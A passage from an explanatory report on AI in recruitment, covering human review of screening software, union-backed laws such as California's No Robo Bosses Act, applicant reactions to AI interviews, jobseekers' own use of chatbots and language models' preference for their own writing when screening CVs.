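With a moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the recommendations did. They differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, by about ten percentage points for these jobs and 14 or 15 for the low-status ones. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "[u]nless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". This slightly understates their acceptance, since they mostly followed the severe bias too.

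Distrusting the software did little to stop people from following its recommendations. Among people who rated the recommendations as poor, those shown recommendations severely biased against White candidates were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs than with no recommendation. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing seemed to follow stereotypes about 13% less, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

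The study is good evidence that a reviewer can pass on a bias without noticing it, but weaker evidence that reviewers would approve obvious mistakes. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and using a recommendation to break a tie is not unreasonable. The software also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to overrule it to avoid a bad choice. Participants chose him anyway in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded, so some were not reading very closely. The participants were not professional recruiters choosing future colleagues, and a recruiter who had used the same software for months might notice a pattern that nobody could see in three rounds.

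Wilson and colleagues say that earlier findings conflict on whether people reduce or amplify a system's bias. *Better Together* found that recruiters chose better when they had a report from an AI interview, so following software can also improve decisions. But *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI might accept inconsistent advice from it.

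Wilson's participants had the CVs, about a minute for each qualified candidate, and complete freedom to ignore the software. An employer whose recruiters worked that way could make a good case to the ICO that the recruiters were meaningfully involved. But the legal test establishes only that a reviewer could have disagreed with the software, so the software may still have decided the result.

The ICO's older guidance advises employers to record each time a reviewer overrides the software. These records are useful but ambiguous, because reviewers who never override it may be careless or may have excellent software. An employer could find out which by adding invented applications to the rejections. If it added 20 strong CVs with falsely low scores, and reviewers reversed 16 of those rejections when the scores were hidden but only 3 when they were visible, it would know that the scores were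 determining the reviewers' decisions. It could then hide the scores until the reviewer had formed an opinion.

### What unions have demanded

Trade unions have mostly asked for human review as a right that workers can enforce together. Since 2021, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, has called for a legal right to human review of high-risk decisions at work, and for a duty on employers to consult unions before using AI for such decisions. In 2024 it published a draft bill with similar provisions that also covered jobseekers. Consultation could reveal a bad pass mark before it was used to reject anyone, whereas an individual right of challenge applies only after a rejection. The 2025 Act gives people only the individual right.

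Sara Steffens, a former official of the Communications Workers of America, told a congressional subcommittee that American unions are winning contracts that require human review of automated decisions. She also said that a workplace representative can raise a problem with a new system on the day it appears (Steffens, in *Testimony of Sara Steffens*). But these arrangements mainly help people who already have a job. A rejected applicant usually has no representative at the firm, and Steffens said that only 10% of American workers belong to a union.

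The "No Robo Bosses" bills in California show the same difference. The 2025 bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools, and to overly broad restrictions on useful ones. The bill would have required employers to tell applicants about the software. But its ban on relying solely on software covered only discipline and dismissal, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, so an employer could still have let software reject every applicant.

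The 2026 version, SB 947, left hiring out. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and it passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September and approved seven of the nine union-backed AI bills in total, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). Unions had told him that the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Rejected applicants would find it hard to organise that kind of pressure because they mostly never meet one another.

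The new law bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on software, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must also give the worker written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision. Only public officials can enforce the law, so a dismissed worker can't sue under it.

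The duty to corroborate is stricter than the ICO's test in one respect, because the reviewer must consult evidence beyond the software's output. It would be harder to apply to hiring, because an applicant may have only the CV that the software has already scored, while an employee of ten years has a personnel file that the software may never have processed. The nearest equivalent would require a recruiter who relies mainly on match scores to also read the CVs of the people she rejects. For the recruiter who stops after the top 25, that would add almost 24 hours of reading per vacancy.

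## AI interviews and the applicants who withdraw

Applicants who want a person to consider them often expect that to happen at the interview, but some now find that the interviewer is a program. An applicant may talk to a program before a recruiter decides the result, or record answers for a program to score. In neither case does the applicant speak to a person, unlike in the Zoom interviews that Burnham criticised.

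### Recorded answers, voice programs and avatars

In the simplest kind of AI interview, questions appear on a screen and the applicant records an answer to each. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the largest platforms for such interviews. Applicants get five questions, with a minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it. One question asks about a time when they were overwhelmed or stressed. The software transcribes the recording and scores the words from 0 to 5 for communication and for qualities such as composure and adaptability. It doesn't analyse the applicant's face or voice. The scoring model was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. Employers can also have their own staff assess the recordings.

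A voice program interviews the applicant in a live conversation. Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes a reply or follow-up question, and a third program reads it aloud. The program that Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested in *Voice AI in Firms* used the same interview guide as the firm's recruiters. It asked about eligibility, career goals, experience and education, then described the job and invited questions. Recruiters assessed the conversation afterwards. Some products also do part of the assessment. The one in *Better Together* writes the recruiter a report on the candidate's skills.

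In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a video avatar conducted simulated interviews for a customer support job. It asked four questions about skills such as empathy and problem-solving, and could clarify them when asked. The experiment varied whether the avatar's apparent race and sex matched the participant's.

### What applicants complain about

David Gwynn, a 37-year-old part-time bartender, had an AI interview with a London hospitality agency in March 2026. The alternative was to wait a month to meet a manager. He told Sky News that the interview was "incredibly alienating" and that without feedback he had "no idea how you're coming across", according to V2 Radio's *Unemployed Britons turning up to job interviews* (2026). The process seems to have worked for him, as he later secured an interview with a human hiring manager.

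Applicants also complain that they can't ask questions. Recorded interviews don't let them, but a voice program can answer questions about the job. Even so, Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants asked the program fewer questions than they asked recruiters. This may not have hurt their chances, because in the recruiters' interviews, applicants who asked more questions tended to get fewer offers. But applicants also use interviews to decide whether they want the job, and someone who asks nothing learns less about it.

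Some disabled applicants face more serious difficulties. The Guardian's *‘Completely horrible’* (2026) reports British jobseekers' complaints, including that the software can't interpret how neurodivergent people communicate and that glitches interrupt natural speech. AutoKaam's *30% of UK Job Hunters Walk Out On AI Interviews* reports that an autistic candidate objected to countdown clocks and blank screens. Software that scores only a transcript won't mark anyone down for avoiding eye contact, as a person might, but a two-minute limit can still prevent someone with a stammer from finishing an answer. Disabled applicants can ask for an adjustment, such as more time or a human interviewer, but only if the employer tells them about the format early enough.

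Accurate transcription matters a great deal for applicants who speak English as a second language. If an applicant says that she managed fifty people and the software writes "fifteen", it scores an answer she didn't give. A human interviewer who misheard her could ask her to repeat it. But a transcript also hides her accent from anyone who might hold it against her. An employer could find out how often transcription errors occur by having people transcribe a sample of recordings and comparing the software's error rates for native and non-native speakers.

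Dina Taylor, an executive at the interview software company HireVue, argues that an applicant who is one of a thousand reveals more in a digital conversation than on paper. This is a good argument if the employer would otherwise have rejected the applicant on the CV alone, but a weaker one if a person would otherwise have interviewed them.

### What withdrawal costs each side

Withdrawing an application is a form of protest when the applicant does it because she objects to the employer's use of AI. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is doing job interviews now*, reported that some unemployed professionals were refusing AI interviews, which they called dehumanising and a sign of a bad company culture. Refusing because of the culture is partly self-protection, since a person who expects to dislike working somewhere has little reason to continue applying.

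Other people drop out because they have found another job or don't have the time. In *Better Together*, 4,323 people applied for employers' vacancies and were all invited to an AI interview, but only 1,108 completed it. The interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, so the other 3,215 shouldn't all be counted as protesters. An employer can't tell which applicants withdrew in protest unless they explain why they left.

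A single withdrawal usually harms the applicant more than the employer. She loses her chance at the job, while an employer with 500 applications still has 499. The employer has more to lose if suitable applicants are scarce, if the best ones withdraw, or if those who withdraw discourage others from applying.

People who already have a job risk less by refusing an AI interview, because they keep their salary. TechRadar's *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (8 November 2026) is about this group. If they refuse and unemployed people can't afford to, the protest will most affect employers who want to recruit from competitors.

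### The Greenhouse survey

The most widely reported figures on withdrawal come from Greenhouse, which surveyed 2,950 active jobseekers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia for a report published in May 2026. Of these, 1,200 were in the United States and 1,132 in Britain. The American figures below come from Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) and the British ones from Digital Today, which mistakenly describes the whole sample as British.

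| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Had had an AI interview | 47% | 63% |
| Had withdrawn because of an AI interview | 30% | 38% |
| Said they would withdraw | 19% | 12% |
| Wanted less AI in hiring | 19% | 19% |
| Wanted the option of a human interview | 45% | 46% |
| Wanted employers to disclose AI at the start | 40% | 44% |
| Wanted an explanation of what the AI measures | 36% | 39% |
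| Thought disclosure should be a legal requirement | 59% | 57% |

In both countries, about half of applicants had withdrawn or said they would. Americans were more likely to have withdrawn already, perhaps because they had faced more AI interviews. Germany had the highest share who had withdrawn, at 42%, according to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026).

When the American respondents gave their reasons for leaving, 33% cited recorded video interviews that AI scored with no person present, 27% cited employers' failure to disclose how they would use AI, and 26% cited monitoring by AI during the process. Seventy per cent said employers had never clearly told them in advance that AI would assess them, and 21% found out only after the interview started.

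Greenhouse concludes that candidates "aren't anti-AI". Only 19% wanted less AI, which supports this conclusion, but about 45% wanted the option of a human interview, which makes it less clear. Someone might be happy for software to schedule interviews but refuse to be interviewed by it. If everyone who wanted a human interviewer could have one, employers would probably use AI interviewers much less.

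The conclusion also suits Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, including Voice AI. Its chief executive describes a 15-minute conversation with AI as "a better front door than a keyword-stuffed resume". A high withdrawal rate doesn't necessarily count against that business, because Greenhouse can blame other companies' badly designed interviews.

The survey also relied on people's memories of what they did. Someone who withdrew for several reasons may recall only the AI, and someone who never learned that software was assessing them can't report withdrawing because of it. Each person counts once, however many interviews they accepted, so the figures don't mean that 30% of British applicants withdraw from any particular AI interview.

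Among Americans who completed an AI interview, 28% went on to the next round, 13% were rejected and 51% heard nothing, including some who were still waiting. The 51% doesn't show that AI interviews are at fault, because human interviewers also fail to reply and Greenhouse gave no comparable figure for them, as Burleigh (2026) points out in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*.

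### What jobseekers said in the autumn

In October, Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) covered a Greenhouse report based on a survey of another 2,832 jobseekers in the same five countries. Greenhouse asked them what they would do if they couldn't talk to a person at first. More of them would prefer a written application alone (36%) than an AI interview (27%), and only 10% would withdraw.

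People who had tried AI interviews were fairly positive about them. For each of the three formats in the survey, between 68% and 71% said the interview let them show their skills well, compared with 76% who said so of their most recent human interview. When asked what would make them more willing to take an AI interview, 49% chose human review of their answers, 40% an explanation of the assessment and 33% the chance to ask questions.

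In November, the careers company Careerminds asked 1,000 full-time workers in Britain about a first interview with AI. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026), 11.2% would withdraw, 33.4% would continue but feel uncomfortable, 24.5% said it would depend on the role or salary, and 30.9% would continue without hesitation. The article describes the first three groups as uneasy, which is an overstatement because people whose answer depends on the role or salary may not be. Its estimate that an employer with 500 applicants could lose about 56 of them assumes that people would act as they said they would and that the employer would invite all 500 to an interview.

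All of these respondents had full-time jobs, so "shunning" is a strong word for what they say they would do. TechRadar's coverage a week after its first article was similarly mixed. *'It would make me think twice about applying'* (Hale, 2026) describes workers as "pushing back" in its headline, but its summary is that applicants "aren't entirely sure about AI interviews".

### Seventy thousand applications in the Philippines

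Jabarian and Henkel tested AI interviews on people applying for real jobs. They worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, a voice program called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 67,056 eligible applications, of which 53,660 were assigned directly to a recruiter or the program.

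The program told applicants at the start that it was AI. A recruiter reviewed every interview, including those conducted by AI, considered the results of a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. Applicants knew this. The experiment therefore tested the use of AI to interview applicants, not to assess them.

Of the applicants assigned to a recruiter, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the program. This is about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, or a 12% increase. As in Cowgill's experiment, the extra offers didn't have to come at other applicants' expense, because the recruiters judged only whether each person was good enough. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month, partly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI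 group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a later version of the paper that the people hired were no less productive.

About 60% of the firm's recruiters predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Jabarian and Henkel think the program did better because it covered more topics and drew out more relevant information. Recruiters may instead have been more generous when reviewing interviews they hadn't conducted, since they gave the AI group fewer low scores. But generosity alone would probably have let in weaker applicants, and the retention and productivity figures show no sign of that.

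Five per cent of applicants ended the AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to a program, and technical problems affected another 7% of interviews. The AI group still received more offers. Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally overall, though they found the AI less natural. Sex discrimination was reported by 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the program and 6.0% of those interviewed by a person.

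When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, so an employer who offers a choice shouldn't assume that the two groups are equally strong. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the AI saved less work than it might seem to.

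After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis, so the appointment is more a reason to want a second experiment elsewhere than to dismiss the first.

### Why the surveys and the experiment differ

The 5% who refused in the Philippines can't be compared directly with the 30% of British jobseekers who had withdrawn, because the first figure describes one interview and the second a person's whole experience. If someone has a 5% chance of refusing each AI interview, and each refusal is independent, the chance of refusing at least one of seven is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. In practice the same people probably refuse repeatedly, and many British jobseekers won't have had seven invitations, so this explains only part of the difference.

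The answers to hypothetical questions, 10% and 11.2%, are closer to the experiment. Unlike survey respondents, applicants who refuse a real interview also risk losing a job, which is especially serious for people who need an entry-level one. The 5% may leave out some objectors who never started the interview.

The applicants also had different views of AI. Most survey respondents in the Philippine experiment expected it to benefit them and society, whereas most people in Greenhouse's five countries doubted that employers used it responsibly. Customer service interviews also follow a fairly standard list of questions, and Jabarian himself thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. An experienced nurse or manager might expect a conversation that the software can't hold.

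The 78% who chose AI may have cared mostly about convenience. A program is available at any hour, and applicants could book it sooner than a recruiter. Gwynn faced a similar choice between software and a month's wait, and his decision didn't mean he liked talking to software. To measure what applicants prefer, an employer would have to offer both interviews for the same day and hour.

The program in the experiment identified itself, answered questions and left the decision to a recruiter, which is much of what people in the surveys asked for. Its success is therefore compatible with widespread opposition to interviews that have none of these features.

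### An experiment that counted withdrawals

Avery and colleagues measured withdrawal directly among 3,296 people in the United States who had applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators in 2024. The researchers told every applicant they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned the next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Others had to interview live with a person on Zoom, or record their answers for either AI or the hiring team to assess.

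| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest by clicking a link | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by a person | 44% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by AI | about 42% |
| Recorded video, assessed by a person | about 39% |
| Recorded video, assessed by AI | about 36% |

Recording the answers deterred far more people than the AI did. Announcing AI assessment lowered completion by an average of three percentage points, which isn't statistically significant, though the true effect could be as large as seven points. Greenhouse's respondents complained about recorded videos that AI scores with no person present, and this experiment suggests that the lack of an interviewer matters more than whether a person or AI does the scoring.

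The researchers then described the jobs to 606 people with suitable skills and asked how they would react to an invitation. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that 35% of applicants had received one, while those invited to a Zoom interview guessed 21%. They also rated their interview less fair, giving it 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 in the Zoom group. People who thought that more applicants had been invited, or that the interview was less fair, said they were less likely to complete it. Discomfort with technology made no significant difference. Many people who withdraw may therefore do so because they think an interview that costs the employer so little is unlikely to lead to a job.

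Strong applicants withdrew too, not only the weak ones an employer might be glad to lose. Among applicants with CV scores in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest when they only had to click a link, and 44% completed a recorded interview.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although both were about equally likely to click to confirm their interest. The gap in completion was similar whether AI or a person did the assessing. This differs from earlier field experiments, in which AI assessment narrowed the gap between men and women, so announcing the use of AI may not help an employer attract women.

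Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters assess the same interviews the AI had scored, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position. These outcomes measure success in the job market, not job performance. The AI's shortlists also included over ten percentage points more women than the recruiters' did. But an employer has scores for only the 40% of applicants who recorded an interview, and can't tell how the other 60% would have scored.

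## Applicants who use AI in return

Applicants who dislike AI screening but need the job too much to withdraw often use AI themselves. Employers complain about this, and an obvious reply to these applicants is that they have lost the right to object to screening software. Whether that is fair depends partly on what they used the AI for.

### From clearer formatting to invented jobs

The payroll manager whose start date the software misread could replace the table on her CV with plain text and change "staff remuneration" to "payroll" to match the advert. These changes are honest, and they help a recruiter as much as the software. *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reported research by CV-Library which found that jobseekers were changing their CVs because they thought AI might read them. CV-Library worried that the race to "beat" AI makes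 it harder for candidates to stand out, although its own formatting advice is part of that race.

An applicant who asks a chatbot to write her covering letter hasn't lied if every claim in it is true, but the employer learns less about how she writes. She could also let a program find vacancies and apply for her, perhaps before she has read the adverts. Each employer then spends time on an application that took her almost no effort.

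Deception means inventing a job, a licence or a referee. In a 2026 Greenhouse report cited in FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*, 86% of recruiters had caught or suspected fraud by candidates in the past year. They most often cited fake references (51%) and exaggerated CVs (35%), neither of which requires AI. Paoli (2025) notes in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* that some applicants also try to trick the screening software.

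*Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) describes candidates who use AI to remove signs of age and seniority from their CVs because they fear human judgement as much as automated screening. This is a harder case to judge, because leaving out a graduation year isn't a lie and an employer rarely has a good reason to want it.

Most of what these applicants do is ordinary job hunting. An applicant who reformats her CV so that software can read it is cooperating with the screening, whatever she thinks of it. Removing signs of age is closer to protest, because she is withholding information she expects the employer to misuse. Claiming a licence she doesn't have is wrong even if she means it as a protest, because it may harm an honest applicant who would otherwise have got the job.

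### More applications, more screening

A chatbot can write a tailored letter in seconds, so applicants send more applications, and the letters start to look alike. Recruiters have more applications to read in the same hours and learn less from each one, so employers rely more on software. Each application has a smaller chance of success, which gives applicants a reason to send even more. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, calls this an "AI doom loop", according to Recruiting News Network's *An AI Trust Crisis*.

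Suppose 20 employers have one vacancy each, and 200 equally suitable jobseekers each apply to 10 of them. Every vacancy gets 100 applications. If everyone applies to all 20 employers instead, every vacancy gets 200, but there are still only 20 jobs:

| | Applications per vacancy | A jobseeker's chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone sends 20 | 200 | 10% |
| One person sends 20, the rest send 10 | about 100 | nearly 20% for that person |
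| One person sends 10, the rest send 20 | about 200 | about 5% for that person |

Doubling the number of applications therefore helps an applicant who does it alone, but not once everyone does it, and anyone who then stops is worse off. At three minutes per application, each employer's reading time rises from five hours to ten. The extra applications would be useful if they brought an employer a better candidate than it would otherwise have seen and the employer could identify that candidate.

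Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. After the release of ChatGPT, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its former level. Employers still filled nearly the same share of jobs, so the fall was almost entirely due to the larger number of applications.

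However, the number of different workers in the sample rose by 46%, while the number of applications per worker rose by only 23%. (The later period was also about three months shorter.) More of the increase therefore came from additional applicants than from each applicant sending more applications. AI may have attracted some of the additional applicants by making it easy to apply, but they could also have come because work was scarce elsewhere.

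### What a cover letter used to reveal

In economics, a signal is something that reveals a person's ability because able people can produce it more easily. Michael Spence described this in 1973, and education is the best-known example. A tailored cover letter could be a signal if good candidates found it easier to write or more worth the effort.

Galdin and Silbert tested this by having a language model grade each application on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job description. Before ChatGPT, an improvement of one standard deviation in this grade raised workers' chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement had the effect of a cut of only about $15. Applications that took longer to write used to get higher grades, but among those written with the website's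 own AI tool, the ones that took longer got lower grades. Good grades also stopped predicting who would complete the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are the paper's most quoted figures, but they come from the simulation, not from observed hiring. The simulated employers had no new test to replace the letters, so a firm that added a good interview might avoid much of the damage. The jobs were small freelance ones, for which people typically wrote under 100 words in a minute or two. A letter that took a weekend to write may have revealed more, in which case employers who relied on such letters have more to lose.

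*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same website responded after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. The data covered 5.8 million applications over eight months. In the paper's latest version, from November 2026, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the website, rose by 22%. Total hiring did not clearly change. This is compatible with the simulation, in which hiring fell by only 1.5%, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. Those who lose out are probably newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

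AI writing can still help the person who uses it. Cui and colleagues found some evidence that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by 5%, though the result was fragile. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports that an older kind of writing software raised the chance of being hired by 8% in a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Clearer writing may have made it easier to see what a candidate could do. But economists at Tilburg University found that ChatGPT improved cover letters without improving the chance of a job, according to a summary by the Shanghai university SUFE, *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026). ChatGPT mostly polished the generic parts, while the recruiters, from firms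 including Philips and PwC, wanted to read about the applicant's motivation.

### Models that prefer their own writing

When software reads the application, the applicant's choice of chatbot may matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing became common. Language models rewrote the summary at the top of each CV, and each model then chose between its own summary and the person's. After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

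The results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those by other models, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. In a simulation with ten applicants competing for four interviews, those who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries, depending on the occupation.

These models are now old, and in the paired comparisons they were given only the summaries, without the rest of the CV or a job description. An employer can also reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the text cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for one model, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside GPT-4o cut its gap to 30, but the small models could then also outvote it on everything else.

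A larger test with newer models found a much weaker effect. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them. When the scoring models were given only the letters, the most favoured writer gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they were also given the CVs, the largest average advantage was 0.12. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed essentially no preference for its own letters.

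In the study's worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. This difference cost about two of the stronger candidates their place in the top 25, in addition to about two who lost it even when everyone used the same model. Real applicants would never divide so neatly. Most people who can't pay would probably use the free version of a well-known chatbot, rather than the kind of small model Pagan and colleagues worry they will be stuck with. People who use no AI at all may be at a larger disadvantage, but the study didn't include them.

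### Real people whom recruiters take for fakes

The models in Pagan and colleagues' test gave the highest scores to letters that closely matched the job advert. Some recruiters distrust a close match. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. One said she looked harder at the experience of applicants who matched perfectly, because "there's no such thing as a perfect candidate". Another treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Several had gone back to relying on "gut instinct" or on whether a candidate would fit the firm's culture, which could easily mean preferring people like themselves. The researchers contacted 560 people to get these 22 interviews, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such habits are.

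*Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reported in November that 89% of employers surveyed by Greenhouse in Britain and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Four days later, TechRadar's headline for *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) was that 90% of recruiters "admit" doing this. "Believe" is more accurate, because recruiters who reject someone as a fake rarely find out whether they were right. An employer also counts towards the 89% after a single mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how many applicants were wrongly rejected.

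Applicants therefore face conflicting pressures. TechRadar's other November headlines describe people rewriting their CVs to get past AI, in *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026), and young jobseekers rewriting theirs for fear of sounding like AI, in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026). Someone could reasonably do both, using a chatbot to match the advert and then removing the signs of it. Polishing a CV with AI is also risky, because in Chen and Xiao's tests, AI-polished wording was among the changes most likely to alter a language model's decision.

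### Whether applicants who use AI can object

The charge of hypocrisy runs as follows:

1. Applicants use AI to apply for jobs.
2. People who use AI in hiring can't fairly object when the other side does the same.
3. An employer who screens with AI is doing the same.

If all three are true, applicants can't fairly object to AI screening.

The first premise, that applicants use AI themselves, is true of only some applicants, about half of the British candidates in the Omni survey. The charge doesn't apply to the rest, or to people who disapprove of AI use by both employers and applicants.

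The second premise is doubtful because people can follow a practice they would like to end. A politician who wants a legal limit on campaign spending can still spend as much as her opponents until the limit exists. In the example with 20 vacancies, a jobseeker who refuses to send more applications while everyone else does halves her chance of a job. But the premise has some force against people who apply in bulk. Someone who lets a program send 300 applications that she hasn't read can't easily complain that each employer owes her a personal reading.

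The third premise is the weakest, because a chatbot helps an applicant make her case, whereas screening software helps to decide it. Employers who doubt a letter can interview her or call her referees, and they lose little if the letter misleads them. The applicant cannot test the software, and she loses the job if it wrongly rejects her.

A closer parallel is an employer that uses AI to write its adverts, as some of those who complain about effortless applications may do. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment on an online job market. Employers offered an AI-written first draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. They made no more matches, because the extra adverts came from employers less serious about hiring, and jobseekers wasted time on them. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that employers could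 pay ten cents or a dollar to use such tools.

Employers also have more reason to disclose their use of AI than applicants do. An applicant must be truthful about her experience, but she has never had to name the friend who improved her CV, and using a chatbot for the same work seems no different. An employer's software affects everyone who applies, and they can't tell that it is being used. Still, an applicant who demands openness from employers should answer honestly if one asks whether AI wrote her letter.

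Employers can lose applicants by disclosing that they use AI. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching. This gives employers a reason not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires it.

The charge of hypocrisy weakens the complaint that AI has come between applicants and recruiters, at least when the complaint comes from applicants who used AI themselves. It doesn't address complaints about false rejections, discrimination or secret scores.

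### What employers have changed

Many employers have responded by adding interviews. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and more than half had added an extra interview with a person, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). This slows hiring down, and 67% of British hiring managers surveyed by the recruitment firm Robert Half said that looking for AI writing does too. Onrec's *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring* (2026), which cites that survey, argues that employers should check whether an applicant's experience is real instead of trying to identify every CV that AI has improved. This is sensible advice, because checking experience can catch invented jobs without penalising applicants who only used AI to correct their grammar.

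Limits on applications would work well in the example with 20 vacancies. If nobody could send more than 10, each pile would shrink back to 100 and nobody's chances would suffer. But a single employer can only limit how many of its own vacancies one person applies for, which may help large graduate recruiters. Freelancer.com limits applications across its whole marketplace, and in 2023 it allowed 6 a month on a free account, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. Applications per job still more than doubled after ChatGPT was released, though they might have risen further without the limits. Letting people pay for a higher limit also favours those with more money.

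An employer can instead ask for a work sample, a short task similar to the job itself. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* points out that applicants can use AI for this too. The employer therefore has to supervise the task or accept AI as part of it. Meeting applicants in person avoids much of the problem, but an employer with 500 applicants can't meet them all, so a person or software must still decide whom to invite. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the people an employer hired before and after making either change in response to AI.

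There is better evidence that employers turn to work history, as they did on Freelancer.com. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its mathematical model, the more applicants differ in how well they can manipulate what they submit, the closer the best hiring rule gets to using only qualifications and work history. But a worker's record can be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could see about a worker apart from the application explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

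Relying on records also disadvantages the young jobseekers Burnham was worried about, who have little work history. Qian and Yu propose accepting people with strong records directly and giving some of the others a second route, based on what they submit. An employer could use a supervised work sample for that second route, which a school leaver with no work history could pass.
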